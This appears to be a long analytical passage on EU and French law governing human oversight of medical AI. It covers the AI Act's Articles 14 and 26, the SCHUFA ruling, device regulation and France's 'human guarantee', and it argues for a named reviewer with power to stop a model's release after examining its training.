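In 2021 the EDPB and EDPS proposed qualified human oversight as a remedy for bias that a system learns. In 2026 they discussed which data people may use to find and correct such bias. The two approaches fit together, because someone still has to choose which groups to compare, decide how large a difference is acceptable and work out what to change. The 2026 opinion does not say who that should be either.

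Its passage on AI literacy comes closest. The Act required providers and deployers to ensure their staff knew enough about AI. The Commission wanted to replace this duty with one for itself and the member states to encourage such knowledge. The EDPB and EDPS objected, arguing that people who develop AI need this knowledge as much as people who use it, throughout a system's life. That would include the data scientists who choose a target. But literacy is a much lower standard than the "highly qualified" oversight the two bodies described in 2021, and it gives nobody the power to stop a model.

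The two bodies also worried about the Commission's plan to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which the EU adopted in July 2026. They recalled that in 2021 they had opposed exempting systems already on the market, and pointed out that a later starting date would exempt more systems. They asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, and gave transparency, not human oversight, as the example.

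A separate set of proposals would change the GDPR itself. The two bodies responded in February 2026 and asked the legislators to keep the prohibition in principle on solely automated decisions, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* reports. In their press release, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) also strongly opposed a new definition of personal data, which they said would significantly narrow the concept. The new definition could affect training more than any change to Article 22. For example, a company might train its model on coded records that only the hospital can link to names. If the law no longer treated those records as personal data when the company holds them, patients could lose their rights over this use, and the request for oversight in paragraph 59, which concerns learning from personal data, would not apply to the model.

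## What EU law now requires in use and in training

The EDPB and EDPS commented on a draft of the AI Act in 2021. The final Act, passed in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems. AI software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess the device before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most diagnostic and decision-support software meets that test. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

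### Article 14, applied to a head-scan tool

Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on head scans and moves suspicious scans to the top of the radiologist's list. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as amended in July 2026. Article 14, on human oversight, has five paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 requires the company to design and develop the tool, including a suitable interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The Act doesn't define "effectively". The company might argue that a working override button is enough, but under the EDPS's definition, oversight is effective only if it improves outcomes.

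Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the company has met the Act's other requirements. The radiologist therefore guards against risks that good data and testing could not remove. Since clinicians often miss most of a model's errors, a company should not rely on her to catch many.

Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the tool's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The company can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both. If a tool only reorders the list, a radiologist still reads every scan, so it needs less oversight than a tool that clears scans by itself.

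Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | With the head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that it often misses small bleeds, and notices if the number of flags suddenly doubles |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | She remembers that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed |
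| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or only a ranking |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can move a scan up the list herself |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can switch it off, and the scans return to the order in which they arrived |

Point (b) is the weakest because it requires only awareness, which did not fully protect the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan from ChatGPT's errors. Better screen design might help more, but point (b) doesn't mention it. Point (d) is stronger, but it covers only what the product allows, so a hospital could buy a tool that is easy to override and still have managers who disapprove of overriding it.

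Article 14(5) requires at least two competent people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data. Article 14 does not require a second reader for a medical scan.

### "During the period in which they are in use"

That phrase in paragraph 1 sets when oversight takes place, and the rest of the article is consistent with it. Paragraph 2 covers risks that may emerge when someone uses the system, and paragraph 4 covers how the provider supplies it to the deployer. The provider has to prepare for oversight during development, but the overseer's work starts when the hospital begins using the tool. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained almost the same phrase. The legislators kept it in 2024 despite the request in paragraph 59 of the 2021 opinion, and did not change it when they amended the Act in 2026.

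Article 14 still has some influence on how a tool is developed. A radiologist can't understand the tool's limits if nobody has measured them, so the company must find out before release which bleeds and which patients the tool handles badly. For similar reasons, Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* advises manufacturers to plan for oversight from the start of development.

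A device that keeps learning after release is in use and in training at once. Its overseer must be able to stop the device and to detect unexpected performance, which would include the effects of a bad update. However, the article doesn't explicitly allow the overseer to reject an update and keep the previous version.

### The hospital's duty to assign people

Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". In the 2021 draft, similar wording about competence, training and authority appeared only in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own. The legislators improved on this by moving the wording into a binding article.

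Article 26 covers most of the conditions for meaningful oversight that van de Sande and colleagues listed, but it doesn't mention time. The "support" it requires could include enough time to check each output, and a hospital that gives a doctor twenty seconds per alert would have trouble arguing that it supports her. But the article also leaves hospitals free to organise their own staff, so a regulator may hesitate to tell a hospital how many doctors it needs at night.

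Hospitals must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the Act had applied when the invented ICU's safety officer had the software switched off in May, the hospital would also have had to inform the company and the authorities. Hospitals must report serious incidents immediately, so if this one had recognised in April that the software had led to a patient going back on a ventilator, it would have had to report that then.

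*The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) cites an EU study in which only 26 per cent of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act. The July 2026 amendments relaxed the general duty to educate staff about AI. Providers and deployers must still take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendments did not relax Article 26, so a hospital must still ensure that the people it assigns to oversight are competent.

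### Duties that reach back into training

The Act generally does not cover research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An authority therefore can't use it to halt a company's training of a new model. However, the company may not sell the finished device unless it can show that it followed certain rules while making it.

**Risk management.** Article 9 requires the provider to identify risks throughout the system's life and to remove or reduce them through design where technically feasible. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article doesn't specify who judges it. The provider must also test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. For the discharge model, the provider could decide before testing how many wrong "fit to leave" results it would tolerate. If the model fails, the provider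 must improve it or keep it off the market, but Article 9 doesn't give any particular person the power to stop or change training.

**Data governance.** Article 10 deals most directly with the choices that shape a model. It covers design choices, the origin of the data, labelling, gaps, possible bias, and assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A company that used medical costs as a proxy for medical need, or readmission within seven days as a proxy for an unsafe discharge, would have to address that assumption. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and must reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

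These requirements are separate from whether the company may use the records at all. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that a dataset can be lawfully obtained and processed and still fail Article 10 because it represents patients poorly. The 2026 amendments also settled the dispute about sensitive data. Hospitals may now use data such as ethnicity to look for bias, but they are not required to do so. The use must be strictly necessary, as the EDPB and EDPS had asked.

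Article 10 requires an examination but does not specify who must carry it out. The company could assign it to an intensivist, a statistician or a junior engineer, and the article gives that person no right to stop or change the training if they find a serious problem.

**Documentation.** Article 11 requires technical documentation before sale, and an annex lists its contents. The company must record what the system is designed to optimise for, its main assumptions, how it obtained and labelled the data, and how it tested the model. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, but signing gives them no power over what the system is designed to optimise for or how the data is labelled. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

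**Quality management.** Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for design, testing and data management, including labelling, and to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for all of these. This is the closest the Act comes to naming someone in charge of training. A careful company might use it to let a clinician veto a training target, but a company could also comply by giving all of these responsibilities to a head of product who is also responsible for the release date.

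**Re-assessment.** A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which for most medical devices involves a notified body. If the first assessment had not covered the invented company's new discharge threshold, the change probably would have counted as substantial, because it affected how many unsafe discharges the software let through. The notified body can keep a retrained model off the market by refusing a certificate, but it assesses the model after training and has no power to change the training itself. A hospital that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties, including those on data.

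For devices that learn after release, Article 15 also requires providers to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data used for later learning. This would cover the model that stopped flagging confused patients because closer care had kept them alive. The provider must address the problem through design but need not appoint anyone to approve each update.

Companies that build on someone else's model have less control. Article 25 requires them to agree in writing with the supplier on the information and technical access they need. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* warns that a medical company may in practice be unable to force a large foreign supplier to hand over its documentation, and recommends making the handover a condition of the purchase.

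Outside the AI Act, EU law gives relevant powers to two people. The first is the person responsible for regulatory compliance, whom manufacturers must have under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the EU's main device law. This person must ensure that each device is properly checked before release, and the company may not penalise them for doing their job. But they can qualify with a law degree and experience in the field, and a Commission proposal of December 2025 would drop the detailed qualification rules, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. The MDR also gives them no explicit power over training. The second is an official at a data protection authority, which can ban a company from processing personal data and so stop a training run. Because that power is meant to protect people's data, an authority would have trouble using it against a model trained lawfully on the wrong target.

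### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023 arose from a refused loan. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender a score for the likelihood that the applicant would repay. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method in general terms but kept the weightings secret. It argued that it only supplied information to lenders, who made the decisions.

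The Court disagreed. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from the agency, and the lender usually wouldn't know enough to give one.

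The same reasoning could apply to a clinical risk score. Suppose a regional health agency calculates every patient's risk and sends the scores to hospitals, which admit almost nobody below a certain score. The agency could not easily escape Article 22 by saying that doctors decide. It would have to rely on one of the article's exceptions and meet the stricter conditions for health data.

The judgment applies less clearly to the discharge model. A hospital that runs the software on its own patients both produces the score and makes the decision, so no outside agency can avoid responsibility by pointing to the doctor. That leaves the older question of whether the doctor's involvement is real. The judgment also concerned contracts. Extending it to a discharge or a diagnosis is an inference, but a reasonable one, since both can affect a person far more than a refused loan.

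It is hard to measure how strongly a doctor "draws" on a score, and the Court set no percentage. If a model is right in 97 per cent of cases, an excellent doctor who checks every patient might overrule it in only 3 per cent, so judging reliance strictly by agreement rates would make accurate models look especially suspect. A record of what doctors thought before they saw the score would help a hospital show how much they relied on it.

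The ruling has some bearing on how developers build a model, because the safeguards the Court mentioned include sound statistical methods and measures to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. In a 2025 judgment about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people can demand an explanation of how their data led to the result. A patient might learn from such an explanation that a discharge model predicts readmission within seven days. She could object to the decision about her, but neither judgment makes anyone responsible for choosing a better target.

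### Medical devices between two laws

Hogan Lovells notes that the MDR does not require human oversight, so it matters a great deal to hospitals and patients whether medical devices stay under the AI Act.

In early 2026, medical devices nearly fell outside most of the AI Act. Annex I of the Act lists product laws in two sections. Products under Section A must meet the duties for high-risk systems directly, while most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply to those under Section B. During talks on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, two parliamentary committees proposed moving medical devices to Section B. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the label "high-risk" without the duties, and that any replacement duties would depend on later rules with no guaranteed date or scope.

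Parliament supported the move, but the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did not. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the Council's position prevailed in the deal of 7 May 2026. Industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany, but medical devices did not. The Omnibus became law in July and postponed the duties for high-risk medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Devices already on sale by then will generally come under those duties only if their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

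MedTech Europe argues that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of rules adds cost without making patients safer. The argument is plausible for risk management and documentation, which the MDR already requires, but much weaker for oversight, for which the MDR has no equivalent requirement.

As a compromise, the Omnibus lets the Commission limit particular duties under the Act where device law gives equivalent protection, and requires it to adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. The Commission could hardly limit Article 14 on that ground while the MDR has no oversight requirement. It can't limit Article 26 at all, because the power covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. It could more easily limit the duties that affect training, above all risk management and quality management, because device law has its own versions. A company would still have to manage risks, but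 perhaps under rules written for devices in general.

### The December 2025 proposal and the missing standard

A separate proposal could still exempt medical devices from the Act's main duties. The European Commission (2025) put it forward on 16 December as part of a revision of device law. It would move devices to Section B and let the Commission write AI rules for them later, in delegated acts under the MDR. The Commission would have to take the AI Act's requirements "into account" when writing those rules.

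The German Medical Association (2026) wants that phrase removed because it would allow weaker rules. It asks legislators to name human oversight and deployers' duties in the MDR itself. This is a sensible minimum, because device law deals mainly with manufacturers, and a rule binding only them would not oblige a hospital to assign a competent doctor.

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that members support removing overlapping requirements and want the Commission to propose AI rules for devices through delegated acts. They also want health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and talks with the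 Council can begin after that. AboutPharma's *Revisione Mdr-Ivdr* shows that governments in the Council were still negotiating among themselves in November. The proposal has not yet changed the law, so a company designing a device today should plan for Article 14.

The proposal could also reduce the number of high-risk devices by changing how device law classifies software. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is now in Class IIa or higher, which requires assessment by a notified body. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* explains that some software for less serious conditions would move to Class I, where manufacturers certify their own products, and would no longer count as high-risk under the AI Act's test for products. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision?* expects little software to benefit. Tools for detecting brain haemorrhages or discharging intensive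 care patients would probably stay in the higher classes.

Companies also lack an agreed technical standard for oversight. Once the EU has published a reference to a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, late standards cause part of the burden on companies. A standard could specify what "effectively" means in Article 14, for example by requiring tests of how many errors users catch. If it only lists features such as a stop button, a device could pass even if its users miss most of its errors.

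### The 2021 requests and the law in December 2026

The entries for the AI Act describe the duties that will apply to medical devices from August 2028 unless legislators change them first.

| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the law provides | Enacted? |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly qualified" human oversight (paragraph 7) | Providers must make oversight possible, and deployers must assign competent, trained people with authority and support | Largely, for systems in use |
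| Protection from solely automated decisions (paragraph 7) | Article 22 of the GDPR still applies, and *SCHUFA* extends it to some scores | Yes, through the GDPR |
| Qualified human oversight "in such processes", probably meaning learning (paragraph 59) | Duties on risk, data, documentation and quality management, but no named person with power to stop or change training | Procedures only |
| Guidelines from the authorities on bias and oversight (paragraph 59) | The Commission issues guidelines on the Act's requirements | Partly |
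| Independent assessment before sale (paragraph 37) | A notified body assesses most AI medical devices, but many other high-risk providers assess themselves | Mostly, for medical devices |
| New assessment after significant changes, with a low threshold (paragraphs 38 and 39) | Required if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or the intended purpose | Partly |
| No general exemption for systems already on the market | Most are exempt until their design changes significantly | No |
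| Correction and deletion of data from the start (paragraph 58) | GDPR rights apply, but the Act adds no duty to retrain a model after a correction | Partly |
| Notice whenever someone's data is used for training (paragraph 60) | The GDPR requires notice, with exceptions, including for research | Partly |
| Early warning of harmful outcomes (paragraph 72) | Deployers must monitor systems and report risks to providers and authorities, but need not warn the patient | Partly |

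## The arguments for extending oversight to training

The AI Act makes companies examine their training data, but it lets them choose who does so and gives that person no power to stop a release. Some advocates want to go further and have qualified people supervise a clinical algorithm from its design onwards. They have had the most success in France, although French law includes less of their proposal than they suggest.

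### France's human guarantee

In 2017 Ethik-IA, an informal group of health professionals and people who work on medical algorithms, proposed a principle called the "human guarantee" of AI. Its founder, David Gruson, who used to run a university hospital, describes the principle in *Pilotage par les données et l'IA en santé* as human supervision upstream and downstream of the algorithm. He thinks supervising every step would block innovation, so he wants professionals, patients and designers to agree on a few critical points to supervise. For the discharge model, one upstream point might be the choice of readmission within seven days as the target. A downstream point might be a regular review of patients the software marked as fit to leave.

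France's national ethics committee took up the principle in September 2018, in an opinion that drew on a working group Gruson had co-led. A month later he explained it to members of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 38*, 2018). He feared that a doctor who is shown a treatment with 99 per cent certainty will just press the button. He also said that learning algorithms discard "aberrant" data, which in medicine are individual patients. This description is loose, since training rarely removes unusual patients' data. But training reduces the average error, so a few unusual patients have little influence on the result.

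Gruson told the members that the greatest ethical risk was too little innovation, and that strict French rules would drive patients to algorithms designed abroad. He asked for only two additions to the law: a duty to tell patients about the algorithm beforehand, and a general principle of human supervision.

### What the French statute requires

Article 17 of France's 2021 bioethics law, Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021* (2021), added a four-paragraph article, L. 4001-3, to the public health code.

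| Paragraph | What it requires | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| I | A professional who uses a device with an algorithm trained on large amounts of data makes sure that the patient knows, and learns of any resulting interpretation | None |
| II | The professionals concerned know about the algorithm and have access to the patient's data and the results | None |
| III | Designers make sure that users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works | Indirect |
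| IV | The health minister issues an order on which devices the article covers and how to use them | None stated |

Only paragraph III binds designers. A company could comply by explaining clearly that its model predicts medical costs, and nobody would have to ask whether cost is a sensible target. The article also has no penalty of its own, as the lawyer Cécile Théard-Jallu told Le Quotidien du Médecin.

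Some drafts went further than the final law. *Amendement n° 1469* (Berta, 2020), which the Assemblée adopted, required a record of what the algorithm did and which data it used, but the final law has no such clause. *Amendement n° 1042* (Berta, 2021) brought the article close to its final form and said that patients must know "beforehand", a word that was later removed. Ménard (2021) proposed in *Amendement n° 547* that doctors be able to understand the algorithms, partly so that medical staff could correct them, but the amendment lapsed.

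Gruson concedes that the words "human guarantee" appear only in the documents accompanying the bill, and that the law defines supervision of design less precisely. He still argues that paragraphs II and III put such supervision into practice. This reading goes beyond the text, because a designer can explain an algorithm that nobody else has supervised.

### What the review panels read

Gruson also proposed "human guarantee panels" of doctors, other care staff and patients' representatives. Every two or three months, a panel would take 20 or 30 files in which an algorithm had given a diagnosis and get a second, human opinion on each. The statute doesn't mention these panels. In February 2023 Ethik-IA and the Paris public hospitals launched a label for organisations that follow the principle, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie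 humaine de l'IA* (2023). By then there were eleven pilot projects, in fields including drug safety and dental health. Their panels include the supplier, users and patients' representatives, and they too review files after the fact.

So the panels examine later cases, not training. In 2018 Gruson wanted someone to check at an earlier stage that the data were medically relevant and that patients had consented to their collection. But he assigned the technical checks before sale to the producer, and described the panels as a way to find out whether an algorithm still worked well. A panel can influence training only indirectly, for example if the supplier retrains the model in response to its criticisms.

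A panel on this schedule would read between 80 and 180 files a year. If a training fault spoils one output in 100, the chance that a year's files contain no example is about 45 per cent with 80 files and 16 per cent with 180. Even if an example turns up, one case isn't enough to show a pattern. The panels are better suited to finding common errors and to questions such as whether doctors have stopped thinking for themselves.

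Panels also remain optional. In 2024, the think tank Terra Nova was still proposing to make them general in its report *IA et Santé*. The French health authority and the data protection authority have since drafted a guide for hospitals, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins* (Renner, Valois and colleagues, 2026). It covers human control, but it excludes companies that supply AI and applies only once a hospital has chosen its software. Parliament may return to the subject soon. Leseul and Berthet, who evaluated the 2021 law for Parliament, expect the next revision in 2028. The ethics committee told a recent Assemblée nationale hearing that it would publish an opinion in November 2026 to guide the revision.

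### The WHO's human warranty

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the idea in June 2021 under the name "human warranty". *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022), the International Telecommunication Union's edition of the WHO guidance, defines it as evaluation by patients and clinicians during development and deployment. As in Gruson's version, professionals, patients and designers discuss where to place the points of supervision, upstream and downstream. The aim is to keep the algorithm's learning medically effective, open to questioning and ethically responsible. A regulator or another supervisory authority should ultimately validate the work.

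Gruson was an observer at the WHO's expert group, so the French and WHO versions are not independent endorsements. The WHO guidance also says the French law requires evaluation by patients and clinicians at critical points in development, but the enacted text has no such requirement. The guidance dates the law to 2019, two years before Parliament passed it, so the description may be of the bill.

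On training, the WHO asks for much more than the French statute does. It calls for tests broad enough to show differences by race, ethnicity, gender and age, with independent oversight of those tests. It also says that if a dataset contains too few people from a minority group, developers may need to give the group a larger share of the data than it has of the population. But the guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't specify who could stop a model that fails.

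### Faults that a single output does not show

The first argument for supervising training has four premises:

1. Some of a model's faults come from decisions about its target, labels or data.
2. A clinician who sees one output at a time cannot detect many of these faults, however careful she is.
3. People who examine the training, and the results for many patients, can detect some of them.
4. Someone should look for serious faults at the stage where people can find them.

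The care management algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need and the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective both support the first two premises. The third premise is less secure. The researchers who found the first fault had unusually rich data, and those who found the second had a readable model, so the cases don't show how often an ordinary reviewer would succeed.

The obvious objection is that there is too much training data for anyone to inspect. France Assos Santé (2025), a federation of patients' associations, says that training an AI to detect one group of eye diseases took 128,000 images of retinas. One person would need about 356 hours to look at them all at ten seconds an image, and more than 2,100 hours at a minute an image.

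But a reviewer can learn a lot without looking at every image. If she checks the labels of 600 images chosen at random and 5 per cent are wrong, the rate for the whole set is probably between 3 and 7 per cent. A table of patients by age, sex and ethnicity takes minutes to read and shows who is missing. What the model is trained to predict can usually be stated in one sentence. The objection shows that reviewers can't be required to inspect everything, but the argument doesn't depend on that. The objection is stronger for subtle shortcuts, such as relying on a scanner's faint texture, which neither a sample nor a table would reveal. To find those, the reviewer would have to ask for the model to be tested at another hospital.

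### One decision and every later patient

The second argument is that a decision made in training affects every patient the model later assesses, so correcting a mistake there keeps it from being repeated across all of them. Skilled people have limited time and should spend at least some of it where it prevents the most harm. The WHO warned that a mistake built into a widely used algorithm could quickly do lasting damage to thousands of patients, as Diplomatic Courier's *WHO Issues Guidelines for Ethical AI in Health Sector* reports.

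Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 hospitals use the discharge model and each discharges 1,200 intensive care patients a year, for a total of 60,000. A poor target causes one unsafe discharge in every 200, or 300 a year. Doctors who spend six minutes on each patient use 6,000 hours a year, though that time also serves other purposes, and they prevent 100 unsafe discharges if they catch a third of these errors. Five people who spend a day examining the target use 40 hours. Even if they have only a 10 per cent chance of noticing the flaw, they prevent 30 unsafe discharges a year on average. The doctors prevent more harm in total, but examining the target prevents far more per hour, so a hospital network has good reason to want both.

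However, the overseer's mistakes affect just as many patients. If she thinks that confused patients cope well on ordinary wards, all 50 hospitals get a model that reflects her opinion, whereas a doctor with that opinion affects only her own patients. The consultants in Glasgow disagreed so much about the same patients that the choice of overseer could matter a great deal.

Leaving out the overseer doesn't remove this risk, because somebody at the company chooses the target anyway. Oversight adds a second judgement to one that would otherwise go unexamined. It works best if the overseer has to point to evidence, such as readmissions among confused patients, and if the company records disagreements instead of overriding them by vote. The risk is also a reason to let the overseer stop a model but not redesign it alone. However, mistakenly stopping a model that would have prevented deaths lets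 those deaths happen, which is why Gruson ranked too little innovation first among the risks.

Another objection is that "every later patient" is an overstatement. Patients and treatments change, so a check made in 2026 is weak evidence of how a model will perform in 2029. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* supports this objection. It reports that researchers still don't test enough how models perform when the data change, and it calls for continuous surveillance after release. Training-stage control therefore cannot replace monitoring, but the case for having both still holds, because monitoring cannot help the patients harmed before anyone notices a problem. The two can also support each other. For example, if the overseer records that the model learned from a unit where confused patients stayed an extra day, the people who monitor the model know to check it again when that practice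 ends.

### Responsibility without power

The third argument is about fairness to clinicians:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if she could have foreseen and prevented it.
2. Clinicians usually can't find out about, or change, the decisions made in training.
3. They nevertheless answer for the care they give with the model's help.
4. So someone with power over training should answer for the faults that arise there.

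On the third premise, Renner and colleagues write that a French health professional remains entirely responsible even when AI assists her, and answers for how much autonomy she gives it. No special liability rules exist for clinicians who use AI. Théard-Jallu reassured doctors that nobody asks them to verify that an AI system is reliable. The two statements are compatible, but a court may still have to decide whether a doctor was right to trust a model she didn't have to test. The court could find that relying on an approved device was reasonable, so the premise is less certain than it sounds.

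Allouche (2021) interviewed seven designers and clinicians for *Le principe de garantie humaine du numérique en santé* and concluded that the human guarantee was necessary but did not settle who is responsible. Seven interviews can't establish how widespread that view is, but the statute, which does not cover liability, supports it.

The WHO suggests instead that everyone who develops or deploys a model should share responsibility, whether or not they could have controlled the outcome. That conflicts with the first premise if responsibility means blame. It makes more sense as a way to compensate patients, since an injured patient needs money whoever was at fault. The philosophers' tracing condition is closer to the argument's conclusion because, under it, the person who understands the system can be a designer.

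Existing law may already serve this purpose. Gruson himself told Parliament in 2018 that it covered most of the harm AI might cause. He said the doctor or hospital would be liable for harm in normal use, and the producer for harm from a malfunction. The one gap he saw was that producers could escape liability for risks that nobody could have known about at the time of sale. A model that keeps learning might become so different from the original that its producer could use this defence. The EU has since adopted a new directive on defective products, so the details have changed. The AI Act will add duties on data, testing and documentation.

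These duties cover most of the tasks that supporters of training-stage control want done, so the objection is partly right. But liability law applies only after a patient has been harmed and someone has traced the cause. The care management algorithm predicted cost accurately, so its producer could have denied that it malfunctioned. The AI Act still has a small but important gap, because it does not require a person with the power to refuse approval to review the training.

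### The people whose records train the model

The fourth argument is that somebody should look after patients' interests while a model is being trained. Patients keep legal rights over the use of their records in training, but a patient acting alone can't see what a model is learning or change its training target. Paragraph 59 of the 2021 opinion probably contains a similar request, and France Assos Santé wants patients' associations to take part in decisions about medical AI.

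The argument for oversight is stronger when nobody asks patients individually for consent. In 2018 Gruson suggested presuming patients' consent to the use of their records in a secure national database, as French law does for organ donation. Under this system, most patients would never make an active choice, and an overseer might be the only person to ask whether a particular use was in their interest.

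The fourth argument, from data rights, gives a say to people whose records the company used, but the people in most danger may be those whose records it lacks. The forty patients with a muscle disease were at risk because the first training set contained no records like theirs. The argument also doesn't apply to properly anonymised records. A patients' representative could speak for both groups, but her reason for protecting future patients would then be their safety, which the first two arguments already cover. The fourth argument does add a reason to respect people whose records helped to build a model, even if the model never harms them.

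A representative may also end up approving what she can't assess, as could any additional approver. A hospital told that doctors, patients and an overseer have all approved a model may check it less carefully itself, even though the model may be no safer. Clinicians often miss errors in a model's output, and there is no obvious reason to expect people who review training to do better.

Researchers could test whether reviewers catch flaws in how a model was trained. They could give reviewers the files of ten models, after deliberately choosing a poor training target or leaving out a group of patients in five of them, and count how many flawed models the reviewers catch and how many sound ones they reject. Without such a trial, a reviewer's signature means little unless the reviewer had seen the relevant results and could have refused to sign.

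### What a minimal duty would contain

A duty that meets these objections can be short. For each model, and for each later version, the provider would have to arrange four things:

- **A named person.** She has enough clinical and statistical knowledge to question the target and the data, or can call on people who do. She is not the person responsible for meeting the release date.
- **Access to results by patient group.** She sees the target, the exclusions and the model's errors by age, sex, ethnicity and relevant illness, with the number of patients in each group.
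- **Power to stop a release.** The provider can't release the model over her objection. It can correct the fault, or ask an outside assessor such as a notified body to review her decision.
- **A record.** She writes down what she examined, which groups were too small to judge, what she decided and why. Hospitals that use the model can read it.

The duty doesn't require a patients' panel or the inspection of every label, and it doesn't apply to research models that aren't used on patients. The AI Act already requires most of the information, so the main new burden would be the person's time. Device manufacturers in the EU must already have someone responsible for regulatory compliance, and they could give that person the new power, as long as she gets clinical help.

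In the invented company, the engineer's change from 4 to 6 per cent would have counted as a new version. The named person would have asked how many more patients the software would mark as fit to leave, and how many patients with those scores had come back. She might still have allowed the change because it would free up beds, but the hospital would have known about it before the night doctor read the screen.

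### A model trained on one hospital's records

Suppose the hospital trains its own discharge model on 10,000 admissions. Renner and colleagues explain that a hospital that makes its own device is both provider and deployer. The hospital would therefore have to appoint the named person itself. They also explain that device law allows hospitals to make their own devices only under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

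The duty works well here in some ways, because she can talk to the doctors who supplied the labels, look up individual records and ask why the team left out certain patients. Nobody can refuse her information by saying it belongs to another company. But she probably knows the people who built the model and may have to work with them for years. A reviewer from another hospital would be more independent and could bring test cases from her own hospital.

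Small numbers of cases are a harder problem. If 6 per cent of 10,000 patients come back or die within seven days, the data contain 600 such cases. An ethnic minority that makes up 2 per cent of patients would account for about 12 of them. If the model flags 9 of those 12 as high-risk, its true sensitivity in that group could be from about 43 to 95 per cent. The named person has the results by group, as the duty requires, but can't tell whether the model is safe for these patients.

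No such table can cover rare diseases. The EU calls a disease rare if it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000 (Germain, Gruson and colleagues, 2025, *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases*). Even at that upper limit, only about five of the 10,000 patients would have a given rare disease, if it were as common in intensive care as elsewhere. The named person could allow the release but have the software show no percentage for patients with such diseases, leaving their discharge to the doctor. She would be using her power over the model to decide which cases must depend on oversight during clinical use.

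Good results at one hospital can also mislead her. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a model for judging the severity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, that a single centre tested on 16,514 images from 3,082 patients. It had an AUC of 0.966 and also did well on 30 new videos, but the videos did not test it in another region. In stomach cancer screening, a trial at one centre found that AI reduced the share of missed tumours from 27.3 to 6.1 per cent. A later trial with 29,514 people at 24 hospitals found no significant improvement in detection. The two trials measured different things, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they give reason not to assume that a local success will be repeated elsewhere. The record should therefore state where the test patients came from, and a second hospital that wants the model should treat its adoption as a new release.

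### A language model that the hospital did not train

Suppose a hospital adapts a general language model to sort referral letters into urgent and routine. Its staff write the instructions and supply fifty example letters, but a company trained the model on text the hospital has never seen. ADN Ouest (2025), a French network of digital organisations, warns that unrepresentative training data can lead such models to suggest diagnoses and treatments unsuitable for particular groups.

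Under the French guide, a hospital that adapts a general model to a use its supplier didn't foresee can become a provider too, or at least share the provider's duties. The hospital would then have to name someone, who could examine the instructions and the examples but not the original training data, and couldn't change what the model has already learned.

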